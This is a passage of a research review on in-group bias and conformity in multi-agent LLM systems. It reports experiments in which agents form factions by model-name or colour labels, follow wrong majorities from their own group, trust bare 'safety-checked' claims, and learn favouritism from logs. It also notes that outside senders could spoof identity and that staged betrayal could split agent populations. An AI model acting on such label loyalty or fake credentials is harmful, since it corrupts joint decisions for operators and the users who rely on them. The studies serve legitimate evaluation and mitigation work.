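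Similar peers also had more influence than dissimilar ones in larger groups. In trials with GPT-4o and four peers, wrong answers from similar peers misled the agent more than wrong answers from dissimilar ones, even when three of the four peers were dissimilar. Across the 57 subjects of MMLU, an older test, the preference for similar peers was stronger in subjects where GPT-4o was less accurate on its own (a correlation of −0.70). Lei and colleagues suggest that agents fall back on identity when a question is hard. The correlation may also have a simpler cause, because an agent that already knows the answer has little need for either peer's answer, which leaves less room for a preference to show.

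### Loyalty, expertise or role-playing

Unlike the arbitrary labels Kappa and Tilon, the personas in this experiment indicate what a person is likely to know, and it is sensible to trust a data scientist more than an artist on a question about statistics. But Lei and colleagues drew their starting personas from many occupations, and an artist's similar peer would usually not be an expert on statistics either. If agents had looked only for expertise, many should have preferred the dissimilar peer, and the preferences should have roughly cancelled out. Expertise is therefore unlikely to explain the whole effect.

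Role-playing is harder to rule out. The prompt tells the model to be a particular person and then shows it the answer of somebody almost identical. A model playing that person may treat the answer as the best available clue to what its character would say. It would then copy the answer without any greater trust in the similar peer or loyalty to it. When the researchers removed the peers' personas from the prompt, the preference fell close to zero. This confirms that the personas caused the preference, but role-playing and in-group favouritism both predict that result.

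The agents also had to answer without writing out any reasoning. Current models often reason before answering, and an agent that checks the facts itself might depend less on its peers. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 date from 2024, so their error rates are not reliable estimates for newer systems.

Either explanation would matter to an operator whose agents receive outside messages. A sender can't easily change an agent's group label, but it can claim to share the agent's job and outlook. Lei and colleagues did not test whether agents would believe such a claim from an unknown sender, since their prompts presented every persona as fact.

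They tested three remedies with GPT-4o on MMLU-Pro. The first was an instruction to judge each answer by its correctness and ignore any similarity with the peer who gave it. The second had the agent write down why each answer might be wrong, then why each might be right, before deciding. The third had the agent imagine the opinions of a logician and a sceptic, then weigh them with the others. All three reduced the preference for the similar peer. The plain instruction reduced it most, even though the other two required three rounds of text for each question. Hiding the personas is another option, but then the agent can't tell when a peer has relevant expertise.

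## Factions that follow model names, September 2026

In Lee's simulation, where agents never had to agree on anything, visible labels made them trust insiders slightly more but hardly split them into camps. In *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues gave mixed groups of agents a joint decision to make, and the groups divided according to whichever labels the agents could see. Most of these labels were the names of the agents' underlying models, such as Qwen or Gemma. Developers often leave such names in prompts and message headers without expecting them to affect anything.

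### Two games with a shared goal

Each agent ran on one of five open models, each from a different family: Gemma from Google, GPT-OSS from OpenAI, Nemotron from Nvidia, Qwen from Alibaba and GLM from Z.ai. Groups of 9 agents used three families, groups of 12 used four and groups of 25 used all five. Some groups had equal numbers of agents from each family. In others, one family had more agents than the rest, such as a 4-3-2 split in a group of 9.

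In every round, each agent votes, then sends its vote and a short message to two peers of its choice. It reads only the messages that peers addressed to it. The researchers used two games:

- In Leader Election, agents vote for a representative. The group succeeds if one candidate gets at least three quarters of the votes within 20 rounds.
- In Exclusion, agents vote for a peer to remove, and a removal takes about two thirds of the votes. The group succeeds if it shrinks to the size of its smallest family, for example from twelve agents to three, within 20 rounds (30 for groups of 25).

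The whole group succeeds or fails together, and no agent earns anything by siding with its own family. Del Giudice and colleagues call such games "no-stakes", a slight overstatement. According to the Leader Election instructions, the leader will speak to humans on the group's behalf, and in Exclusion the losing agent leaves "the system". An agent might take either as a reason to want a member of its own family to win or survive.

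The researchers changed only the labels. With hidden labels, an agent saw its peers as "agent_3" or "agent_7". With true labels, it saw its own model family and those of its peers, as in "agent_3 (Qwen)". With shuffled labels, every agent received a false family name, which its peers also saw. In further runs, colours such as teal and coral replaced the family names. The team ran each combination of game, group and labels 50 times.

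### How to measure a faction

The measurement starts with an agreement graph, a network in which each link shows how often one agent's vote matched what another had told it. Suppose agent 1 writes to agent 2 in five rounds and states its vote each time. If agent 2 casts the same vote in the following round on three of those occasions, the link from agent 1 to agent 2 has a weight of 3 ÷ 5 = 0.6. In general:

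weight(i → j) = rounds in which j's next vote matched the vote i sent ÷ rounds in which i wrote to j

Because of the division, two agents don't get a strong link merely by talking a lot.

The researchers then divided the average link weight for pairs with the same label by the average for pairs with different labels. If these averages are 0.6 and 0.3, the ratio is 2. A ratio of 1 would mean that labels made no difference. Pairs that never had contact count as zero, so the ratio also rises when agents write mainly to others with the same label. It therefore measures homophily in contact and agreement together. To test whether chance could explain a high ratio, the researchers reshuffled the labels 1,000 times for each run in the analysis and recalculated the ratio each time.

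A ratio above 1 doesn't prove that there are factions, since every agent could lean slightly towards its own label in an otherwise well-mixed group. The researchers therefore ran the Louvain method, an algorithm that looks for clusters with many links inside them and few between them. They gave it only the agents' matching votes, not their labels.

Finally, they scored how well the clusters matched the labels, using a measure called adjusted mutual information (AMI). The score is about 0 when the match is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect, as when nine agents form three clusters and each cluster contains exactly the agents with one label. Del Giudice and colleagues use the term "factions" only when two tests of the ratio and two tests of the AMI are all statistically significant after a correction for running four tests.

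Matching votes don't show that one agent persuaded another. Two agents labelled Qwen could vote as a bloc even if each decided separately to back a Qwen candidate.

### Agents grouped by the announced name

Two games, three group sizes and two kinds of roster make 12 experiments for each type of label. None of the 12 with hidden labels showed factions, and all 24 with true or shuffled family names did. The table gives the lowest and highest AMI across the six experiments in each cell:

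| Labels the agents saw | Clusters compared with | Leader Election | Exclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Real families | 0.02 to 0.08 | 0.02 to 0.08 |
| True family names | Real families | 0.24 to 0.53 | 0.55 to 0.76 |
| Shuffled family names | Announced families | 0.18 to 0.35 | 0.55 to 0.69 |
| Shuffled family names | Real families | 0.04 to 0.18 | 0.03 to 0.29 |
| Shuffled colours | Colours | 0.18 to 0.31 | 0.72 to 0.95 |

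When the model names were shuffled, the agents clustered by announced family rather than real family. If Qwen agents had sided with each other because they think or write alike, the clusters would still have followed the real families. The real families passed the tests for factions in only two of the twelve shuffled experiments, both with families of four, three and two agents. In such a small group, giving every agent a false name forces all members of one real family to share the same false name, so the real and announced groupings overlap.

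In Exclusion, shuffled colours produced cleaner factions than shuffled family names in every roster, which rules out the idea that agents were reacting to the reputation of particular companies. Factions may have been cleaner with colours because a colour can't contradict what a model has learned about its own identity. When the team gave models a false family name and asked which family they belonged to, the models repeated the false name in 78% of answers and gave the real one in 11%.

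Factions were no weaker in groups with families of equal size, so agents weren't simply joining the largest family. The factions also didn't depend on one model, though Gemma seems to have contributed a lot. When the researchers removed or replaced it, the AMI for true names in Leader Election fell to between about half and three quarters of its earlier value.

### Loyalty or a way to coordinate

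The agents talked openly about the labels. In the 12-agent games, no message mentioned a model family when labels were hidden. When true labels were shown, about 60% of Leader Election messages and 32% to 39% of Exclusion messages mentioned one. In one shuffled run, a Qwen agent labelled GPT moved its vote to another "GPT" agent, explaining that "supporting a Qwen representative weakens our collective influence".

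Del Giudice and colleagues also checked whether agents might respond to a familiar writing style. They calculated the probability that each agent's model assigned to its peers' messages. Models assigned slightly higher probability to text from their own real family, whether or not the agents saw any labels, but the factions didn't follow this pattern. The researchers then calculated the probability that each agent assigned to its peers' votes just before it cast its own. Agents assigned higher probability to the votes of peers with the same announced label, even when the label was false.

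This looks like loyalty, but it could also be a clumsy attempt to coordinate. Neither game has a right answer, so agents need a way to narrow down the candidates, and a shared label is an obvious one. Agents used words such as "team" and "count" more often with shuffled labels than with true ones, which fits either explanation. An agent in Exclusion proposed removing a "GPT" agent because that would reduce one family from three members to two and leave the others at three, a reason that has more to do with group sizes than with hostility.

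Another reason the Exclusion results are poor evidence of hostility is that the rules required every agent to name someone for removal, so no agent could leave outsiders alone.

Either way, voting in blocs works badly in these games. A leader needs nine of the twelve agents' votes, so if four families of three vote as blocs, three families have to agree on one candidate. Two allied families have six votes, which is enough to block any other candidate but not to elect their own.

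### What the labels cost

| Game and group size | Success, hidden labels | Success, true labels | Rounds | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader Election, 9 | 100% | 96% | 6.9 → 9.8 | 91,000 → 161,000 |
| Leader Election, 12 | 99% | 86% | 7.2 → 10.5 | 114,000 → 208,000 |
| Leader Election, 25 | 99% | 84% | 7.9 → 10.9 | 216,000 → 403,000 |
| Exclusion, 9 | 100% | 89% | 12.0 → 13.9 | 166,000 → 227,000 |
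| Exclusion, 12 | 82.5% | 50% | 17.3 → 18.8 | 219,000 → 295,000 |
| Exclusion, 25 | 8% | 0% | 29.9 → 30.0 | 623,000 → 711,000 |

The arrows run from hidden to true labels, and failed runs count as having used every round. Del Giudice and colleagues summarise the change as a fall in success from 96% to 81%, with about 30% more rounds and 55% more tokens. The figures for success and rounds match the averages without the 25-agent Exclusion game, which almost no group could win. With that game included, average success falls from 81% with hidden labels to 67% with true labels. The token figure matches the average with that game included, but without it the increase would be about 63%.

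The cost of each success may matter more to an operator who pays by the token. In Leader Election with 12 agents, labelled groups used 2.1 times as many tokens per successful run as unlabelled ones.

Shuffled names also reduced success, though groups with shuffled names succeeded slightly more often than groups with true ones in every game that any labelled group won. Showing labels clearly causes the reduction. It is less certain that the factions cause it, because labels also give agents something extra to discuss. Comparing runs with strong and weak factions under the same labels would help to settle this.

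### A test with right answers

In Leader Election, an agent has no better reason than a label to prefer one candidate over another. The researchers therefore repeated the game with GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult multiple-choice science questions. Each agent states its answer and its vote, and the elected leader's current answer becomes the group's answer. The sensible strategy is to vote for the peer with the best argument.

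Factions still appeared. The AMI was 0.28 to 0.40 with true family names and 0.00 to 0.05 with hidden labels. With shuffled names, the clusters again matched the announced families (0.17 to 0.31) better than the real ones (0.07 to 0.17). Groups of nine gave a correct answer 82% of the time without labels and 75% with them. Groups of twelve did so 72% and 64% of the time. These declines include games in which the group never chose a leader, not only wrong answers.

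One run shows how a label can lead to an error. A Qwen agent had worked out the correct answer to an astronomy question but voted for another Qwen agent with a different answer, noting in its reasoning that Qwen models are "usually reliable". In the next round, two Qwen agents gave it the same wrong answer, and it adopted that answer. The group elected the agent that the first Qwen agent had voted for, with seven of nine votes, and got the question wrong.

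Del Giudice and colleagues limit their claims to text-only decision games with up to five open model families. They haven't tested closed models, larger groups or agents doing more realistic work. They designed both main games themselves because no existing benchmark suited the question, and the science test uses the same election rules.

### Following a wrong majority

The Qwen agent in the astronomy example changed its answer after hearing from two insiders, but it had also reasoned about the question again, so it is hard to say how much the label mattered. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026) measured the label's influence under tighter control.

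They adapted an experiment by the psychologist Solomon Asch, who in the 1950s asked people which of three lines was as long as a fourth. Before each participant answered, several actors gave the same wrong answer, and participants went along with them about 32% of the time. In a 1990 version by Dominic Abrams and colleagues, participants followed the wrong answer 58% of the time when it came from their own group and 8% when it came from another.

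Soffer and colleagues tested 12 open models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, on nine tasks. These included a text version of Asch's line-comparison test, science questions and logic puzzles. A model first answered each question alone. If it was right, it received the question again in a fresh prompt, below the answers of seven "participants" who had all chosen the same wrong option. They measured conformity as the share of these trials in which the model switched to that option.

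The researchers had written the seven answers in advance, so only one model was active at a time. When neither the model nor the participants had a group, conformity was 13.3%. With groups, it changed as follows:

| Groups | Wrong majority from the model's group | Wrong majority from the other group |
|---|---|---|
| Blue and Green | 16.4% | 4.2% |
| AI and human | 17.4% | 11.8% (not significant) |
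| Own model family and GPT | 16.4% (not significant) | 6.9% |
| Average | 16.7% | 7.6% |

The models discounted outsiders more than they favoured insiders, and the meaningless colours produced the largest discount. Ten of the twelve models conformed more to a majority from their own family, but the family effect was not statistically significant because of one small Llama model. That model followed the unlabelled majority 40.8% of the time, far more than any other model, and conformed less whenever there was a label of any kind.

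Human outsiders were the exception, since a wrong human majority had about as much influence as an unlabelled one. Soffer and colleagues suggest that models may not discount human answers because they are trained to take people seriously. But they point out that a model may assume that unlabelled "participants" in a study are human, which would make the two conditions practically the same. Wang and colleagues' agents also stopped favouring insiders when they believed the other group was human. In both experiments, the models treated humans differently from other out-groups, but the reason remains unclear.

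Resisting outsiders helped here only because the outsiders were always wrong. In another test, one of the seven participants gave the right answer. Conformity to the wrong answer was 16.7% when all seven were insiders and wrong. It stayed about the same, at 16.4%, when one of the insiders was correct, but rose to 21.4% when the correct participant was an outsider and the other six were insiders.

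So a correct outsider made the error more likely. The single different label may have made the group boundary more noticeable, as repeated labels seem to have done in Lee's trust experiment. If that is the reason, the group would be more likely to listen to a dissenter without a label.

Letting the models reason before answering removed most of these effects. Conformity without groups fell to 6.7%, and the averages for insiders (8.1%) and outsiders (5.6%) no longer differed significantly from it. Only the colours still had a small effect in both directions. But group labels can still affect models that reason. Del Giudice's agents wrote thousands of characters of reasoning per turn and still formed factions. Reasoning may help a model resist group influence when it answers a question it can check, but help much less when it chooses allies.

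A label can influence the model without a shared group. In another test, the researchers gave the model no group and described the seven participants as either safety-checked or unchecked AI systems. The safety credential was only a few words in the prompt, with no supporting evidence. The model chose the wrong answer 19.6% of the time when the participants were described as safety-checked and 6.2% of the time when they were described as unchecked.

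Most of the tested models date from 2024. Each saw its peers' answers only once, so the study can't show whether the effect grows or fades when agents keep talking.

### Hiding the labels

Del Giudice and colleagues recommend telling agents only what they need for the task, such as what a peer can do, and leaving out the peer's model name. In their games, this prevented factions and saved tokens. It also requires no new training.

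*When Identity Skews Debate* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025), published in final form at a computational linguistics conference in July 2026, provides related evidence. It studies debates in which agents answer a question, read a peer's answer and then answer again. The prompts normally mark which earlier answer was the agent's own and which was the peer's, but the researchers removed these marks.

They looked at cases where the two answers differed, and compared how often the agent adopted the peer's answer (conformity) with how often it kept its own (obstinacy). In their model of the debate, the gap has two parts:

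conformity − obstinacy = (belief difference + identity bias) ÷ total weight of the agent's beliefs

The belief difference is how much more the agent already believed the peer's answer than its own. The identity bias is the extra weight the agent gives an answer because of who wrote it. All the agents in a debate ran on the same model, so the belief differences should cancel out on average, and any remaining gap should reflect identity.

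On medical questions, Qwen-32B adopted the peer's answer 80.0% of the time and kept its own 19.2% of the time, a gap of 0.608. Without the marks, the figures were 51.2% and 48.8%, a gap of 0.024. The model also gave up correct answers less often without the marks when the peer was wrong, a relative fall of 64.3%, but it corrected its own mistakes 14.9% less often when the peer was right.

Across five models and four sets of questions, the marks made agents more deferential to peers in 18 of 20 cases. But removing the marks didn't always remove the bias. Llama-8B's gap on the medical questions went from 0.151 to −0.157, so it switched from preferring the peer's answer to preferring its own about as strongly. The experiment supports the idea that agents judge answers more evenly when they don't know the source, but it hid only whether an answer came from the agent itself or a peer, and it didn't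 test groups.

### What hidden labels leave visible

A model's family can be recognised from its writing style even when its name is removed from the prompt. In *Can Multi-Agent LLMs Identify Their Peers?*, Dietrich (2026) collected analyses that Claude, GPT, Gemini and Mistral models had written of political statements, with all identity labels removed. A small classifier trained on such texts identified the families with an F1 score of 0.978 out of 1 on statements it had never seen. Claude Sonnet 4.6 identified the correct family out of four 70.4% of the time without any examples, and 99.6% of the time after seeing 40 labelled ones. Dietrich concludes that full anonymity would require rewriting the agents' messages as well as their prompts.

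For now, this seems to be more of a future problem than a present one. Del Giudice's agents didn't split by family when labels were hidden. Their models found text from their own family slightly more predictable, but the agents may not have been able to use that clue. Without a label, the models named their own family correctly in only 35% of answers, and an agent that doesn't know its own family can't tell which peers belong to it. In Dietrich's test, Llama-3.3-70B did no better than chance without examples, and even with them it chose the right family in only 38.7% of cases. But Claude's results suggest that stronger models could recognise members of their own family, and Del Giudice and colleagues didn't test any closed models.

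Hiding names makes agents cooperate more, but it can also make a system harder to supervise if nobody keeps a record of which model each agent runs on. If an agent spreads false information, the operator needs to know its model and provider to fix or replace it, and to check whether other agents on the same model have the same fault. Del Giudice and colleagues therefore propose that the orchestrator, the program that runs the agents and passes on their messages, should keep a full record of identities but not show it to the agents.

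Agents can still keep track of each other when model names are hidden. When Del Giudice hid the family labels, agents kept their individual numbers, so an agent could remember that agent_3 had misled it, though agents may not use such memories fairly. Hiding model names does remove a clue to a peer's expertise, as hiding personas did in the experiment by Lei and colleagues. The operator can replace the name with a description of the peer's skill, provided the operator has measured that skill.

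An unknown sender from outside can still claim to be a fellow Qwen or a certified safe system, and an agent that sees no official labels has nothing to check the claim against. Soffer and colleagues recommend that software outside the model verify identities, and that each agent commit to an answer before it sees anyone else's. Committing first helps even when labels have to stay visible, because a label can't affect an answer the agent has already given.

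## Do agents favour the group or copy what it does? October 2026

In the experiments with model names, agents saw both each other's labels and each other's votes, so agents labelled Qwen could have voted together because of the name or because each had watched the others do so. To separate these explanations, Chen tested fifteen OpenAI models and three Claude models from Anthropic in about 4,400 small simulated societies. Chen concludes that agents favour their group mainly because they have watched its members favour each other, and that the label alone does little once giving has a cost. The evidence for copying is strong for the more capable models, but the claim about labels needs some qualification.

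### Ten rounds, then single choices

A standard society has eight agents in two groups with arbitrary names, such as Blue and Gold. The program reshuffles the names for every society and calls the agents A1 to A8. In each of ten rounds, every agent divides ten points between one insider and one outsider, and the program adds each division to the logs of the agents involved. A line might record that A7, a Blue, gave this agent four points and gave A2, another Blue, the other six. An agent's log is its history, and it holds about thirty events after ten rounds.

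Each agent then makes a series of separate choices between two recipients. Every choice has a fresh prompt, with no memory of the other choices. Matched prompts differ in one respect, such as whether they include the log. The two main measures are differences in favouritism (the insider's points minus the outsider's) between matched prompts:

cue effect = favouritism with labels but no history − favouritism with neither

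history effect = favouritism with labels and a history − favouritism with labels but no history

Suppose an agent splits its points evenly when it sees neither the labels nor the log, gives the insider two more points than the outsider when it sees only the labels, and gives the insider seven more when it sees both. Its cue effect is 2 and its history effect is 5 (7 minus 2).

Chen ran these choices in two versions. In the costless task, the agent must give away all ten points, as in the published minimal-group experiments on language models. In the stake task, it can keep as many as it likes, so it has to choose between its own score and somebody else's, although the points are only numbers in a prompt.

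### What a stake changes

The table shows both effects, in points out of ten, for seven of the eighteen models:

| Model | Cue effect, costless | Cue effect, stake | History effect, costless | History effect, stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 9.57 | 2.25 | 0.43 | 7.75 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.86 | 1.55 | 1.22 | 4.76 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 6.23 | 1.84 | 0.42 | 3.77 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.62 | 2.73 | 1.91 | 4.45 |
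| GPT-6 Astra | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.00 | 0.42 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.00 | −0.08 | 0.00 | 0.07 |

GPT-5.6 Terra, one of three versions of GPT-5.6 in the study, is the clearest case. When nothing was at stake, the label alone produced 9.57 points of favouritism and the history added 0.43. When something was at stake, the label alone produced 2.25 points and the history added 7.75.

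Both pairs add up to exactly ten. Each sum is the favouritism with labels and a history, minus the favouritism with neither. An agent that sees neither can't tell the insider from the outsider, so that baseline should be close to zero. Terra therefore gave the insider practically everything in both tasks after ten rounds, and the stake changed only how it behaved before it had any history. In the costless task, the label had already raised favouritism almost to the maximum, so the history could add very little. An experimenter who used only that task would have concluded that history hardly matters.

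This ceiling doesn't explain every model's result. GPT-4.1 mini had more than three points of room left in the costless task, but its history added only 0.42, which is not clearly different from zero.

The general pattern holds widely, though. When agents could not keep points for themselves, the cue effect was above three points on twelve of the OpenAI models. When they could, it fell by about two to seven points on all twelve, and the median fell from about 6 to about 2. With that stake, the history effect was between about 3.5 and 8 points on eleven OpenAI models, 2.45 on GPT-4o, and small or absent on GPT-4.1 nano, GPT-4o mini and GPT-6 Astra.

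Part of the large label effect in the costless task came from a sentence in the prompt telling agents that they would receive nothing either way. When Chen deleted that sentence, the share of choices that gave one recipient all ten points fell from more than half to 25%.

A small cue effect in the stake task is hard to interpret because the points agents keep limit how much favouritism they can show. Without a history, agents kept between 3.4 and 8.7 of their ten points, depending on the model. An agent that keeps eight can favour the insider by at most two points, by giving the outsider nothing. In one version of the prompt, agents kept about four points and the cue effect was about 2.6. The insider therefore got roughly 4.3 of the remaining six points and the outsider 1.7, which is far from even, although Chen describes the agents as dividing the rest almost evenly.

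Agents also became more generous after ten rounds, when most models kept fewer than three points. Greater generosity could produce a history effect by itself. An agent that always gives insiders three quarters of what it gives away would have a favouritism of 1.5 if it gave three points and 5 if it gave ten. Its history effect would be 3.5 although its preference had not changed. Live play therefore can't show how much of the history effect is a stronger preference for insiders, and the experiments with scripted histories are better evidence.

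The finding that cues have a small effect also applies only to decisions where an agent has to give something up. Choosing whom to believe usually doesn't require that, and Soffer and colleagues found that colour labels had a large effect on this choice without any history.

### How much history it takes

Chen varied the number of rounds from 0 to 20. The history effect grew with the number of rounds on most models, while the cue effect stayed flat. The history effect reached its maximum after two rounds on Terra and its sister model GPT-5.6 Luna, and after about five on GPT-5.4 and o4-mini. On GPT-4.1 and o3, it was still rising after ten.

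The effect also extended to strangers. The program added one line to the log about two newcomers, one in each group, who had not yet dealt with anyone. With a stake, ten rounds of history raised GPT-4.1 mini's favouritism between the newcomers by 3.49 points, almost as much as between existing members (3.77). Agents evidently apply what they have seen to anyone with the same label.

On GPT-4.1 mini, the only model in this comparison, the history effect fell from 5.95 in groups of two to 3.49 in groups of nine. In a society split into groups of three and nine, it was 5.8 for the minority and 4.3 for the majority.

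The size of the effect depends heavily on how the prompt is written. Chen tried four wordings, and the history effect stayed within a range of two points on only seven of the fifteen OpenAI models. A version in plain prose removed the effect on GPT-4.1 mini, from 3.77 to −0.10, and cut it from 2.45 to 0.58 on GPT-4o. On nine stronger models it stayed above 2 in every wording, and Chen makes the paper's strongest claim only for those nine. This restriction is sensible, because an effect that disappears when the instructions are rewritten in plain prose is a poor guide to how small models will behave in real products.

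The study is also a preprint, and each result for a model is based on only four to eight societies. Fifteen of the eighteen models come from one company. The Claude models were given only six of the tests, some in a reduced form, and did not include Anthropic's most capable model.

### Histories written in advance

In live play, agents create the history that later influences them. If they start with a bias, they see a biased log and may continue it. To break this circle, Chen replaced the real log with scripts:

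- **Polarised:** each group favours its own members.
- **Even-handed:** everyone splits the points five and five.
- **Reversed:** the agent's own group favours the other group.
- **Conflicting:** both groups favour their own members, but the insider in the final choice has been stingy towards the agent (0 to 2 points each time) and the outsider has been generous (8 to 10 points).

In the final choice the agent could keep points. The prompt did not show the recipients' labels, but the log still recorded which group each of them belonged to. The table gives average favouritism, with negative numbers for choices that favoured the outsider:

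| Model | Polarised | Even-handed | Reversed | Conflicting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 8.96 | 0.24 | −9.01 | −8.85 |
| GPT-4.1 | 6.42 | 0.76 | −6.44 | −1.62 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 5.97 | 1.15 | −5.04 | 4.31 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7.21 | 0.85 | −5.44 | −0.24 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 5.61 | 0.02 | −6.72 | −7.51 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.74 | 0.03 | −5.91 | −4.80 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.83 | 0.00 | −3.23 | −4.02 |

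After the reversed history, all eighteen models switched to favouring the outsider, in line with the log. Greater generosity can't explain the switch, because it would only enlarge whatever preference an agent already had.

After the even-handed history, all fifteen OpenAI models still averaged a little above zero, and five were above one point. Chen's finding of no evidence of a fixed preference for the in-group is therefore slightly too strong. Some lean towards insiders may remain, though it is very small compared with Terra's swing from almost +9 to −9.

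The reversed history also bears on Barrie and Törnberg's objection that agents may be reciting published research from their training text. An agent reciting Tajfel's minimal-group finding would favour its own group whatever the log contained, so recitation of that finding can't explain why agents favoured the other group after seeing their own members do so.

The training text could still explain the results more generally, since it also covers conformity and the repayment of favours, and dividing points between two arbitrary groups is one of the most familiar games in this field. The reversed history shows that agents aren't acting out one famous experiment, but it doesn't prove that they would behave this way if they had never been trained on any social psychology.

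### Copying others or repaying them

In the polarised history, the insiders also gave the agent the most, so an agent that favours them could be reciprocating instead of copying the group.

Chen tested this indirectly by splitting the polarised log in two. In one version, agents saw only their own past divisions, yet favouritism was still 6.33 points on Terra and 5.36 on GPT-4.1. Neither repayment nor conformity to the group can explain this, because the log did not show what the agents had received or what anyone else had done. These agents were continuing their own pattern, which is perhaps unsurprising, since a language model's basic training is to continue text.

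When the log contained only other agents' divisions, favouritism was 8.43 on Terra and 5.84 on GPT-4.1. So a log of either other agents' divisions or the agent's own is enough to produce most of the effect. Chen's summary, that favouritism is conformity to observed group behaviour, fits the result for other agents' divisions better than the result for the agent's own. A broader description would be that these agents continue whatever pattern of treatment they find in the log, including their own.

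In the conflicting history, which sets an individual's record against the group's, eleven OpenAI models sided with the generous outsider and the four smallest sided with the stingy insider. For models in the middle of the range, showing the group labels could reverse the preference. GPT-4.1 favoured the generous outsider by 1.62 points when the choice did not show the labels, and the stingy insider by about 0.5 when it did. GPT-4o shifted the same way, from 1.27 points in favour of the outsider to about 1.4 in favour of the insider. For these models, showing a group label partly cancels what an agent has learned about a particular peer.

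### New names for familiar agents

After ten rounds of live play, most models favoured insiders even when the final choice did not show the labels. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, still favoured them by 6.58 points. The agents might have acquired a lasting preference for their group, or they might have recognised A2 by name and looked up its team in the log.

Chen gave the two recipients new random names in the final choice and left the log unchanged. With labels hidden, favouritism then fell to about zero in fourteen of the fifteen OpenAI models and to 0.11 in Haiku. The favouritism agents had shown without labels therefore came from recognising individuals.

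That result was almost inevitable, because nothing in the new prompt connected either recipient with the log. The version with visible labels is more informative. In that version, the new names changed favouritism by at most 0.4 points in eleven models and at most 1.4 points in the others. When the label was visible, agents treated an unknown insider nearly as well as one they had dealt with for ten rounds.

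The paper presents the alias test partly as a correction to Lee, but Lee's simulation found no bias when labels were hidden, so there was none for the test to explain.

The test shows that hiding group labels works best when the operator does it from the start. Agents that already know who belongs to which group can keep favouring insiders by name. Changing the names as well would stop this, but it would also erase the reputation each agent had earned.

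### Models that split evenly until they see others take sides

GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, split the points five and five in 590 of 592 replies in live play. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 also treated insiders and outsiders almost identically, with or without a stake. Anyone who tested the three models only in live play would probably have called them unbiased.

Under the polarised script, Astra's favouritism rose to 5.61 points and Sonnet's to 5.74, while Opus reached only 0.83. According to Chen, Astra is fair in live play because its agents begin with an even split, see a log full of even splits, and continue. Astra seems to follow other agents much more than its own past. It showed only 0.23 points of favouritism when given a log of its own polarised choices, compared with 4.96 when given a log of everyone else's. The difference was smaller for Sonnet, at 1.61 and 3.63.

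Opus favoured outsiders by 3.23 points when its own group did, but it hardly followed when its group favoured insiders. It also rewarded a generous outsider over a stingy insider by about four points, so it was clearly reading the log. The experiment can't show whether Anthropic deliberately trained Opus's reluctance to copy favouritism towards insiders or the reluctance is a side effect of something else.

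These results give good reason to distrust a fairness test in which every agent runs on the same fair model. A society that mixed Astra with Terra would reveal more, because Terra's agents would start favouring their own group early, giving Astra's agents a polarised pattern to copy.

### Attack from outside and betrayal from within

The scripted logs show that agents can learn to take sides from what they see. To study events that might split or unite a group, Chen let societies play ten real rounds and then wrote several versions of rounds 11 to 15. In one version, nothing special happened. In a second, the other group excluded, blamed and robbed the agent's group. In the betrayal version, two named members of the agent's own group targeted the agent personally, and the rest of the group went along.

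Attack by the other group had no general effect on favouritism. It raised GPT-4o's favouritism by 2.4 points and lowered GPT-5.1's by 2.0, and the average effect across models was not distinguishable from zero. This is limited evidence against the common idea that an outside enemy unites a group, because Terra, Luna and GPT-5.4 already gave insiders nearly everything after ten ordinary rounds, so an attack could hardly have increased their favouritism. The agents could also only give or withhold points, with no way to strike back, so the result doesn't contradict the finding from the virtual town, where agents told to feel threatened became more hostile.

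Betrayal had a much stronger effect. On a questionnaire, agents rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they identified with each group. Betrayal lowered their score, the rating for their own group minus the rating for the other, by three to nine points. According to the paper, the score went from strongly positive to negative on every OpenAI model. But in the later runs that tested ways to repair the damage, o4-mini's score was about zero after the five bad rounds and GPT-5.6 Sol's was zero or slightly below, so "negative" is too strong for those two.

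On twelve of the fifteen models, betrayed agents also gave much less to insiders who had taken no active part in the betrayal. They kept the points rather than giving them to the other group, holding on to eight or nine out of ten on most models. Agents that only watched an insider being mistreated lost about half as much identification with the group as the victim did.

Persuading agents that their own side has turned on them seems more likely to divide a population than staging an attack from outside. The agents would probably stop sharing with anyone, which could damage a joint project as much as open conflict between two camps. In this study, though, the agent's own log recorded the betrayal, and an agent that only heard about it from a stranger might react differently.

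### Paying to leave

In a society with two groups, an agent that left its group after an attack would have to join the attackers, and almost no agents said they would. Chen therefore added a neutral third group and let agents give up three of their ten points to change groups.

On thirteen of the fifteen models, no agent paid to leave when nothing had happened. After betrayal, 92% to 100% of agents paid to leave on fourteen models. After an attack by another group, every agent on GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and Astra paid to leave, as did 30% to 72% of agents on o3, o4-mini and the leading GPT-5 models. Of those who left, 82% to 100% went to the neutral group.

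GPT-4.1 and Astra agents had said in the questionnaire that they would stay, but all of them were willing to give up points to leave. An operator who surveyed them after an attack would have wrongly expected them to stay. An outside attack may not make agents favour insiders more, but it can still lead the whole group to leave if there is somewhere else to go.

An offer to leave could hint to agents that they are expected to leave. Agents in quiet societies didn't leave, which suggests that the offer alone isn't enough to make them go, but an offer combined with an attack might still prompt them to follow a familiar story.

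### Invitations

Agents also left when nobody had mistreated them. With a standing invitation from the neutral group, 24% to 80% left, compared with 1% to 7% without one.

A separate experiment shows how much this depends on the model. Agents were split into three groups of four with visibly unequal wealth, and each agent was offered a free move to another group, keeping its points. Across 2,304 such offers, agents on eight models accepted none, and agents on six others accepted at most 10%. Agents in the poorest group rarely moved to a richer one, usually explaining that their own group had supported them. Tajfel and Turner's theory predicts that people in a poorer group will try to move up when the boundary is open.

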